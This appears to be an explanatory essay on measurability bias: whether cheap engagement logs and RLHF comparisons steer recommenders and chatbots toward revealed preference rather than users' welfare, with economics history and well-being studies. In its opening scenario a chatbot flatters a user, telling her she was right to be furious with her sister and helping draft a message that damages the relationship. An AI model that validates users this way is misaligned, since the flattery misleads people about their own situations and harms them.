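# Does ease of measurement push AI training toward revealed preference and away from welfare?

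## What does it mean for ease of measurement to bias an AI system's goal?

Developers train many AI systems on records of how people respond to them. A recommender system, which picks the next video, post or song, learns from what its users click and how long they watch. A chatbot learns partly from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers can collect these records cheaply and in enormous numbers, while finding out whether a product has improved anyone's life takes surveys, follow-up and time. Measurability bias is the tendency to target a quantity because it is easy to record, even when something else would better measure what people want. The worry is that this bias pulls AI systems toward serving the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, and away from serving their welfare.

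Suppose Ruth opens a video app at nine in the evening to find out why her bicycle chain keeps slipping. She finds a repair video within four minutes, watches it to the end and taps the like button. The app plays something else, and she stays until a quarter past eleven. She watches thirty-one short clips, most of them funny, and a longer video about a local planning dispute, where she leaves an angry comment. Before bed she asks a chatbot whether she was right to be furious with her sister over a cancelled visit. The chatbot replies that she was. She gives the answer a thumbs up and sends her sister a message that the chatbot helped to draft.

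The app's log holds the start and stop time of every clip Ruth watched, her like, her comment and her return the next day. The chatbot's operator can store the conversation, her thumbs-up or thumbs-down and her next visit. If somebody had asked her at half past eleven, she would have said that the repair video and a few of the clips were worth her time, and that she had meant to be in bed by ten. Nobody recorded how the evening affected her, either. She slept badly, she can now fix the chain, she laughed a lot after a miserable day at work, and she and her sister will not speak normally again until spring.

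The log is evidence of Ruth's revealed preference, which is what an observer infers that she wants from what she chose or did. The idea comes from economics, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Her welfare, or well-being, is how well her life goes for her, whatever she chose or said. Welfare is different from moral goodness, because apologizing to her sister might be the right thing to do whether or not it made Ruth's life go better for her.

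Ruth's stated preference is not a reliable guide to her welfare either. She might call the clips a waste of time when they were what got her through the evening. But the log is less informative in one respect, because it records actions without the reasons for them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to a post because it made them angry, click on an item to find out what it is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. Engagement is the industry's word for logged actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey written partly by people who work on large recommenders, defines engagement as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or somebody else, which allows for the possibility that the correlation fails.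 Engagement is in that sense a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one they want.

### What choices could tell us about welfare

Whether a log could in principle record Ruth's welfare depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually group theories of welfare into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the problems with each.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the early utilitarian, valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Robert Nozick objected with the experience machine, an imagined device that would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. If hedonism is right, people's choices track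 their welfare only as well as they predict what will please them and act on those predictions. Ruth may have watched the thirty-first clip because she enjoyed it, or only because it came next.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. On the simplest version, satisfying any current desire makes a person better off, so choices seem to be nearly the right evidence of welfare. Derek Parfit raised a problem for this version and others close to it by imagining a free drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the taker with a very strong desire for it every morning. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, the addict's life would be going very well. Desire theorists have therefore given priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or have asked what the person would want if fully informed. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should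 Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) draws a similar distinction for online feeds. It defines revealed preferences as choices among the options people happen to notice, and considered preferences as the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. A log contains only revealed preferences. It also records that a user clicked on something but not whether she got what she wanted, which is what determines her welfare on a desire theory.

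Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, make a life better even when they bring no pleasure and satisfy no desire. Critics find this elitist, and one reply is to count the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them. Choices reflect these goods when people happen to pursue them. Ruth's log shows that she watched a repair video to the end, so an observer might guess that she learned something, but it contains nothing about her sister.

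So choices bear directly on welfare under a desire theory, most directly under the version with the worst counterexamples, and under the other two only through further assumptions about how people choose. (Economists came to rely on choices partly because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, which makes their discipline an older case of the same question.)

Even if satisfied desire is all there is to welfare, behaviour may not reveal what people desire. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from observed behaviour a reward, meaning a numerical score for outcomes, that the behaviour would maximise. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, point out that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, and that when people behave irrationally nobody can in general recover the right one. Ruth's two hours fit a woman who loves short videos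 equally as well as one who likes them mildly and gives too little weight to how tired she will be tomorrow. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) makes the related point that two people who tend to visit the same places may still differ a good deal in how they weigh the journey against the visit.

### How a log becomes a goal

A log affects what people see when engineers train software to predict its entries and use those predictions to choose what to show. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes the usual steps. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts what may be billions of remaining items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, typically using predictions of how the user will react to it. The highest-scoring items go into the feed,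 often after a final step that keeps it from repeating one topic or source.

The score is where the goal sits, and X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has made its version public. The description that X (2026) published with its code in May lists fifteen actions that a model predicts for every post and user, among them liking, replying, sharing, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

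Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a later release, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Rare actions have large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise hardly count. To use invented probabilities, the model might give Ruth a 10% chance of liking a calm post about the planning row, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. On those three terms the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. A goading post on the same subject might have a 4% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.04% chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.094, or about 0.176. The goading post ranks higher, although Ruth is less likely to like it and four times as likely to report it. The real formula has many more terms and the system adjusts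 the sum afterwards, so this example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't predict anyone's feed.

People pick the weights and keep changing them. Mick, a user who follows the code, reports in an unofficial thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, that the weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" was −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 by early December. Ease of measurement could therefore influence what the company records, which records it trains the model to predict, how it sets the weights, and which figures managers use to judge whether a change to the formula worked.

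A recommender's score could also include data other than behaviour. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* names two sources. One is annotation, often by paid workers who label items. The other is surveys, which companies typically give to a very small fraction of users. Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations. A company can train a model to predict the answers, then add its predictions to the scores it computes for people it never surveyed. In principle it could do the same with a measure of well-being. But long-term well-being is still a major open problem for recommenders, according to the paper, because somebody has to define it for the setting, measure it in a running product and optimise for outcomes that arrive months or years later.

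Chatbot training needs a score too, and developers commonly build one out of comparisons. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a language model that can already produce fluent answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, usually a paid rater working from written guidelines, marks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings or reactions and gives any answer a single number. In the standard form, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their two scores:

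P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either one. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. The developers then train the chatbot by trial and error to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

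That formula uses only the differences between answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore have no natural zero and cannot show whether either answer did the user any good. A rater shown two replies to Ruth's question about her sister would pick the one that seemed better, and might be right, but would not learn what happened after Ruth pressed send. Developers can also fit a reward model to the reactions of users like Ruth, but she gave her thumbs up before the consequences occurred.

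Here too, the technique does not determine which data a developer uses. Benthall and Shekman list three things from which a developer might learn people's best interests: observations of their behaviour, statements of their preferences, and direct measurements of their well-being. They recommend using well-being measurements alongside the other two, because well-being scores reflect a person's whole life and may be a noisy measure of one product's effect.

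### The claim, and what would count against it

If the machinery can take any of these signals, something else must explain which ones developers use. The claim under test is that ease explains a good part of it, with consequences for the people served. It has three parts:

1. Developers choose easily recorded signals because those signals are easy to record.
2. Easily recorded signals favour revealed preference over stated preference and welfare.
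3. A system trained on them serves people's welfare worse than a system trained on some available alternative would.

Each can be false while the others are true. Clicks might be easy to measure and dominate training without harming users. Or training on engagement might harm users for reasons unrelated to ease of measurement, in which case a free and perfect measure of well-being would not change Ruth's feed.

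Part one is about causes, so the ideal test would be to make well-being as easy to record as a click and see whether developers switched to it. Without that test, we have to rely on weaker ones. It would count against part one if developers regularly chose signals that were hard to collect over easy ones, or if a better signal became easy to collect and training did not change. Evidence that another motive, such as profit or respect for people's choices, determined which signal developers used would also count against it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American social media users, participants' reflections pointed to platforms' incentives as the reason engagement metrics persist. Users are not well placed to know a company's motives, but incentives are an obvious rival explanation to ease of measurement.

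According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), companies widely abandoned recommenders that drew on people's ratings of content because those systems predicted behaviour less well. This seems to count against part one, since the companies already had ratings and gave them up for poor performance. But performance here meant predicting behaviour, which a company can easily check against its own logs. Ease of measurement may have influenced the companies' earlier choice of what a good system has to predict.

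Part two is an empirical claim, though it can look true by definition because a log records what people did. A tap on "not interested" is no harder to store than a like, and it comes much closer to Ruth telling the app what she wants. A thumbs up on a chatbot's answer is both an action and a verdict, and whether a rater's comparison counts as a revealed preference at all is open to dispute. Part two would be doubtful if the easily collected signals that developers use turned out to reflect mostly what people say or judge, or if a stated preference were the easiest thing to collect in some products.

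In part three, an "available" signal is one that the developer could have collected at the time, with its own costs and errors. The fair comparison is with such a signal, because every proxy falls short of perfect knowledge of how people fare, and showing that clicks do too proves little. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned users to a system trained on engagement or one trained on, say, survey answers, then compared how the two groups were doing some months later. If the second group fared no better, part three would fail for that product and that alternative.

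Such an experiment needs a measure of welfare other than choice, because otherwise engagement would come out ahead by definition. The best measure depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would use reports of mood, a desire theorist would rather ask whether people got what they wanted on reflection, and an objective list theorist would look at friendships or at what people had learned. Supporters of the other theories could object to a result that held on only one of these measures, while a result that held on all of them would not depend on first settling what welfare is.

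## Why did economists measure welfare by choices, and what did they find when they measured well-being too?

Economists argued over a version of this problem long before the internet. Many British economists of the late nineteenth century took "utility" to mean satisfaction and thought that a good policy was one that increased its total. In the 1930s, their successors began to replace satisfaction with choices. They had two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One was that anyone can observe a choice, while only the person who feels satisfaction seems able to observe it. The other was that many economists thought people should judge their own good for themselves. Only the first reason is about measurement, so it matters how much of the change it explains.

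### Doubts about satisfaction

Robbins (1932) rejected a popular argument for redistribution. According to this argument, the more income a person has, the less she values an extra pound. A rich man therefore values his last pound less than a poor man values his, so moving a pound from one to the other must raise total satisfaction, as long as it doesn't harm production much. Robbins found this plausible at first sight but thought it was wrong, because it moves from comparing one person's uses of money to comparing two people's feelings.

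Robbins wrote that we can find out whether a man prefers one thing to another at today's prices by asking him, or by offering him both and watching what he chooses. But we can't find out whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Each man may insist that he gets more, and a blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction. Robbins was willing to assume for convenience that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, but he didn't consider that assumption scientific.

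This is a weaker case for relying on choices than one might expect. Robbins allowed asking people as well as watching them, so his test admits stated preferences on the same terms as revealed ones. He thought that no evidence could settle a comparison between two people's satisfactions, so he was not choosing an easy measure over a difficult one. He also did not think that choices show what is good. A market is in equilibrium when nobody, given their means and the prices, would rather have bought something else, and Robbins insisted that there is "no penumbra of approbation" around that idea. Individual households cannot buy some ends for themselves, such as immunity from infectious disease in a city. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprint of his 1938 reply to a friendly critic, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of their differences very slender and described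 his own politics as a provisional utilitarianism.

Samuelson's 1938 paper introducing revealed preference starts from a different complaint. By then economists had stopped treating utility as a quantity with units and worked with the rates at which a consumer would swap one good for another. Samuelson pointed out that if we cannot learn about utility through introspection, many people will doubt that we can learn about those rates that way either. He also objected that economists were arguing in a circle if they assumed something about the rates only because it led to plausible demand curves.

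His way out was to begin with purchases and impose a consistency condition on them. Suppose a shopper buys basket x at prices p when a different basket, y, would have cost no more. If she later buys y at some other prices q, then x must now cost more than y:

If p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

Here p·x means the cost of basket x at prices p. Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and apples £1 a kilo, and a shopper spends £10 on six loaves and four kilos. She could have bought four loaves and six kilos for the same money. The next week bread costs £2, apples still cost £1, and she spends £14 on four loaves and six kilos. Her old basket would now cost £16, which is more than she has, so her choices are consistent. An economist can also conclude that she is worse off, because she now has a basket she turned down when she could afford either one. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson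 aimed to draw such conclusions from purchases alone. This conclusion assumes that her tastes stayed the same and that she buys what is better for her, and purchases alone cannot confirm either assumption.

Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson was defending a theory of utility in which people rank their options without assigning amounts to them. Moscati therefore calls it misleading to cast the young Samuelson, as later writers often do, as a behaviourist who wanted to rid economics of anything mental. So the two founders of the choice-based approach worried about what anybody could know, and neither seems to have preferred choices because they were easy to record. Their theory was still convenient, because it needed only prices and quantities, which businesses already recorded.

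### The argument from respect

The other reason for relying on choices would hold even if well-being could be measured perfectly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can. Ruth knew she had had a miserable day at work. An outsider who saw only her watching clips until a quarter past eleven would probably have misjudged what the evening was worth to her.

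That is an argument about knowledge, and someone with enough data might one day defeat it. A second argument, about authority, doesn't require Ruth to be right. She is entitled to decide how she spends her evening, and a stranger who overrules her for her own good claims an authority over her life that he doesn't have. The economist John Harsanyi called a principle of this kind preference autonomy. He held that a person's own wants are the only final test of what is good for that person, although he was willing to correct wants that rested on mistakes of fact.

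Robbins also gives a reason that concerns power. In a footnote on economic planning, he says that a planner who takes control of what people spend and save destroys his means of learning what they want. The planner must then either interpret their ends for them or substitute his own, and Robbins expects him to substitute his own: "Scratch a would-be planner and you usually find a would-be dictator." Anyone who proposes to replace choices with a welfare score has to explain who will define the score, and what happens to people whose idea of a good life differs from the one built into it.

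*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) adopts the view that choices guide us "because they are choices", and that preferences and utility are only devices for summarising and predicting them. Economists more often suppose that choices matter because they reveal some underlying objective. The economist Robert Sugden goes further than Bernheim and Rangel, arguing for giving people opportunities even when their preferences are too incoherent to reveal anything. If either Sugden's view or theirs is right, we could have an excellent, free measure of Ruth's well-being and still have a reason not to use it to decide things for her.

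I think this is a serious argument, but it supports less than it may seem to. It gives other people a reason to leave Ruth's decisions to her. It doesn't show that her decisions make her life go well, or that a company that predicts her next click is deferring to her. Earlier in the day, Ruth also decided to be in bed by ten. Respect for her choices extends to that decision and to what she says when asked, and it gives no reason to favour the choices that happen to be logged.

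### What choices leave out

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticised economists' practice of defining utility by choice. If an economist sees you choose x over y, he says you have revealed a preference for x, and he defines your utility as a number that is higher for whatever you prefer. By this definition, you almost always maximise your own utility as long as your choices are consistent, whether you are an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant. Sen objected that this approach presumes too little, because there are other ways to learn about people's welfare, such as asking them. He also thought it presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

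Sen's main example of such a consideration is commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you act from sympathy when you stop it, and you benefit too. You act from commitment if hearing about it leaves you feeling no worse but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong. Somebody who acts from commitment knowingly picks the option that is worse for her, so her choice is misleading evidence about her welfare. In a 1973 lecture, Sen had made a related point about two prisoners who each refuse to betray the other. An observer would infer from their behaviour that each cares about the other's sentence, but they may only be following a moral rule.

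*Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) examines how defenders of revealed preference respond to Sen. They argue that his objections don't damage the modern version of the theory, because economists who use it don't deny that people have motives and mental processes. That may save the theory as a description of behaviour. But if "preference" covers duty, habit and spite as well as self-interest, satisfying someone's preferences doesn't necessarily benefit her.

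Choices also depend on beliefs, which can be false. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Hausman thinks preferences are evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests, well informed and good at judging, but poor evidence otherwise. So how well a choice indicates welfare depends on facts about the chooser that can't be learned from the choice alone.

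Psychologists found a case in which people seem to choose the worse experience. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They appear to have chosen based on their memory of each trial, and how an episode ends strongly affects how people remember it.

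Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin drew the general distinction in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choice, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens, added up over time. They argued that researchers could measure experienced utility from moment-by-moment reports. Bernheim and Rangel mention doubts about whether this is feasible and object to letting an economist construct a measure of experience that conflicts with what people do. One could also argue that the volunteers had to live with their memories, so a better memory was worth something to them.

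Bernheim and Rangel propose instead to keep choice as the guide to welfare but accept that it doesn't always rank the options. They call x unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Ruth could go to bed at ten, watch clips until eleven, or watch clips until three in the morning. At lunchtime she would choose bed at ten, but at ten o'clock she chooses clips until eleven. She never chooses three in the morning when either of the others is available. This rule ranks both earlier bedtimes above three o'clock, but does not rank them against each other.

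To get a ranking, an analyst has to discard one of the conflicting choices, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. They want evidence that the person misunderstood her situation before a choice is discarded. A standard example is the American visitor to London who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. We can learn nothing about what he wants from his "choice" to be hit by a car. Ruth's evening is harder to judge, because her lunchtime self may have been wiser for being away from temptation, or people may plan too austerely at lunchtime and appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choice patterns alone cannot settle this, so the analyst needs either other evidence or a value judgement.

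### Studies that recorded both

Economists have since gathered other evidence by asking the same people about both choice and well-being. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and colleagues described pairs of options to patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, students at Cornell University and a national telephone sample. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that left time for six. Respondents said which option they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The two answers agreed about 83% of the time.

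When respondents said they would choose against their predicted well-being, they tended to favour options that offered more money, or more of things like purpose, control over their lives, status and their family's happiness. Some of this looks like Sen's point, since people sacrifice their happiness for others. A desire theorist or an objective list theorist might also say that purpose and control are parts of welfare that a happiness question misses. The choices were hypothetical and respondents only predicted their well-being, so the study cannot show whether anyone's life would have gone better if they had chosen differently.

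In a study published in 2014, the same team surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, a decision with real consequences. Questions about life satisfaction implied trade-offs closer to those in the students' rankings than questions about momentary happiness did, but no well-being question reliably reproduced those trade-offs. The gap between choice and well-being therefore depends partly on which well-being question a researcher asks.

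The experiment closest to Ruth's evening comes from *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would have to be paid to give up the site for four weeks. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. Multiplying the mean by 172 million American users gives a total benefit from Facebook of about $31 billion every four weeks. The researchers then randomly selected some of the people who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate their accounts.

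Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and reported slightly higher well-being. The gain in well-being was 0.09 SD on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. When the month ended, they used Facebook less than the control group did and asked for less money to give it up again. In a much larger experiment around the 2020 election, which Allcott and other colleagues reported in 2025, leaving Facebook improved an index of emotional state by 0.06 SD.

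So people demanded substantial payment to give up something whose absence made them feel, on average, a little better. This is the clearest conflict between a price and a well-being measure in this literature, but there are ways to reconcile the two. Users may be willing to feel slightly worse in exchange for news, contact with distant relatives or a way to organise a local club. Participants knew whether they had deactivated Facebook, which could have affected their answers. The experiment also excluded everyone who had asked for more than $102, and those people might have suffered more from leaving. It is harder to explain why people asked for less money afterwards, because this suggests that they had overestimated what they would miss.

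Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for mistakes without relying on a well-being scale. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), they gave about 2,000 Android users an app that recorded their screen time, and let some of them use it to set binding daily limits for themselves. Those who could set limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on social media, browsers and video, though nobody paid them to cut down. The researchers paid another group to reduce their use, and that group kept using their phones less after the payments stopped. The researchers then fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model, unlike the 22-minute drop, which shows people choosing at one time to restrict what they would choose at another.

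A different problem arises when everyone's choice depends on everyone else's. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it. The average was $59, and for Instagram it was $47. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the college, including the respondent's own. On average, students were willing to pay for that to happen, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. It was sensible for each student to use an app that the others used, so neither a log of their use nor the price each would ask to leave alone would show that many of them wished the app did not exist.

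The evidence in these last two studies consists of choices and stated prices, so the dispute may draw too sharp a contrast between revealed preference and welfare. Some of what a log misses would show up if people were offered different choices, such as whether to limit their use tomorrow or quit as a group. But offering those choices takes an experiment, while clicks can be logged without one.

### Can anyone trust a well-being scale?

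These conflicts are harder to interpret because economists have no perfect measure of well-being. They mostly rely on questions such as "How satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10?" Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made the most damaging technical criticism of such questions in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). People report happiness in ordered categories, and their answers don't show how far apart those categories are.

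The same survey answers can support different conclusions about which group is happier, depending on how the answers are scored. Suppose that everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another half the people are "very happy" and half are "not too happy". If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are scored 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. If being very happy is really worth 10, the second town's average rises to 5.5, but if it is worth only 2.2, the average falls to 1.6. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of income, age and unemployment, and found that they could reverse the standard results by rescaling the answers in ways they considered plausible.

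Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik have argued that such a stretch may be unlikely, because reversing many of the main findings requires people to use the scale in a very uneven way. Other researchers compare medians instead of averages, because stretching a scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used about 700,000 observations from Germany, Britain and Australia to show that people who give low scores are more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods afterwards. The relationship was close to a straight line. This defence still relies on choices, since it validates the well-being question by checking it against them.

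People may also use the numbers differently, so Ruth's 7 might be her sister's 5. Benjamin and colleagues have tried to correct for this by having respondents rate things that are the same for everyone, such as how dark a circle is, and adjusting for those who favour one end of the scale. The problem matters much less in a randomised experiment, because people who tend to score high or low should be spread equally across both groups. It would matter again if the treatment changed how people use the scale, for instance if a month away from Facebook gave them a new idea of what a good week is like.

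A deeper doubt is that people may adapt to almost anything, in which case their ratings may stay much the same whether their lives improve or deteriorate. A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 out of 5, hardly above the neighbours' 3.8, but the accident victims rated theirs at about 3.0, which suggests they had not adapted much. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini later surveyed Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draw and found that large prizes still raised life satisfaction. So people do not generally adapt completely. Sen's worry remains that people who have long been poor or oppressed may report contentment because they have stopped hoping for more. Measuring choices has the same problem, because people who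 have stopped hoping also stop choosing what they think they cannot have.

On balance, the objections are stronger against fine comparisons between different populations than against a randomised comparison within one population. They give a company or a government some reason, apart from the cost of collecting it, to distrust a well-being score.

### GDP and its would-be successors

Governments have had longer than technology companies to replace an easy measure with a better one. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of what an economy produces in a given period. Since it values goods largely at the prices people pay, it is somewhat like a record of choices. Simon Kuznets, who helped design national income accounts, warned that one can scarcely infer a nation's welfare from them. In 2009 a commission set up by the French president and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul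 Fitoussi recommended shifting the emphasis of official statistics from production to well-being.

The most recent attempt is *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the Secretary-General appointed in May 2025 and which included Stiglitz. The report proposes 31 indicators to use alongside GDP, ranging from healthy life expectancy and homicides to life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Data availability and frequency of publication were "central considerations" in choosing them, and the group favored figures that countries already produce regularly. But it also included some "frontier" indicators that few countries collect well, and marked the gaps where no good measure exists.

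They also attribute part of GDP's influence to its quarterly release. Several of the proposed indicators arrive two to four years late, and many countries do not regularly run the surveys needed to measure life satisfaction. GDP is also a single number, whereas a minister with 31 indicators cannot tell whether the country is better off when some go up and others go down. The group discussed combining them into a headline figure but could not agree on one. It describes two options. The one it calls readily operational is household income adjusted for inequality, which relies on widely available data and includes no reports of well-being. The broader option would add health, environmental quality and perhaps other things, but nobody has yet estimated how much weight people would want most of these to have. At the end of June, member states were still discussing the scope of the negotiations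 that would follow, according to the United Nations (2026).

This looks like measurability bias, and the experts partly describe it that way, but GDP is easy to measure today partly because people decided earlier that it was worth measuring. Kuznets and his colleagues had to assemble the early American figures from scattered records, and governments have since spent decades paying statisticians to keep the accounts up to date.

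Some governments have tried to bring well-being into particular decisions. The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lets officials count a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a 0-to-10 scale, as a benefit worth about £13,000, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. They can add this to a project's other costs and benefits. New Zealand's government organised its 2019 budget around well-being priorities and put NZ$1.9 billion into mental health. Both governments kept using their existing measures, including GDP.

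In British medicine, a measure that is harder to obtain has come closer to replacing an easier one. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on what to pay for, generally compares treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year, rather than just by their price and the months they add to life. This unit counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. To work out how much less, researchers interviewed about 3,000 members of the British public in the 1990s and asked, for example, how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given set of problems. The answers supplied weights for a questionnaire that a patient can finish in a couple of minutes, with one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The interviews were the expensive part, but their results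 could be reused for years, and each patient then only had to answer five questions.

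## Why would developers train on the signal that is easiest to collect?

A team that runs a feed has less time than the researchers behind the health questionnaire and far more decisions to make. It needs data to train a model, and then needs to find out quickly whether the new version beats the old one. Even if nobody believes that clicks are what matters, four things can lead the team to train on the signal that is easiest to collect: the volume of data that models need, the speed at which companies decide, the large samples needed to detect small effects, and the way firms reward their staff.

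### Volume and speed

A recommender has to learn which items suit which people, across vast numbers of both. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a Netflix model that learns to predict the next event in a member's history, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Its developers trained it on trillions of tokens, the small units that make up those histories, which is more data than surveys could supply.

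Suppose a million people each watch thirty-one clips in an evening, as Ruth did. The app logs 31 million examples of what held somebody's attention. If it asks about one clip in a thousand and 1% of people answer, it collects 310 opinions. It can train a model on those opinions to predict the rest, but such predictions tend to be weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

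Speed matters most when a company decides whether to launch a change. It usually runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, launch tests typically last a week or two and compare measures such as clicks and the number of items people see. Teams also have goals that run for six to twelve months, and the company has overall goals such as revenue and the number of daily users. A company's leaders could sincerely care about well-being while all its launch decisions leave it out, because well-being rarely changes measurably in two weeks.

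A short test can mislead a company even about how users will behave. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. A two-week test would probably have counted against the change. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) note in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* that medical researchers face the same problem, and in AIDS trials have used counts of a type of white blood cell as a stand-in for deaths.

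### How many people does a test need?

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule of thumb for the size of each group, or arm, in a test:

n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure (its standard deviation squared), and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. By custom, the company accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, which is rounded to 16. Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample.

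Suppose a change raises the share of items people click from 10% to 10.1%. The variance of a yes-or-no measure at that rate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and δ is 0.001. Each arm therefore needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.000001 = 1.44 million impressions, where an impression is one appearance of an item on someone's screen. The app with 31 million clips an evening would log enough for both arms in less than a tenth of an evening.

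This is a little too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the observations are independent, and Ruth made all thirty-one decisions in the same tired mood. Zhou and colleagues describe a test that should have taken one week by the simple rule but needed four once they accounted for repeated observations of the same users. Even then, the company only has to wait for more clicks.

Suppose that the change also improves well-being by 0.01 standard deviations. If we measure well-being in standard deviations, its variance is 1, so each arm needs 16 / 0.0001 = 160,000 survey answers. At a 1% response rate, the company must invite 16 million people for each arm, and the people who answer may not resemble those who don't.

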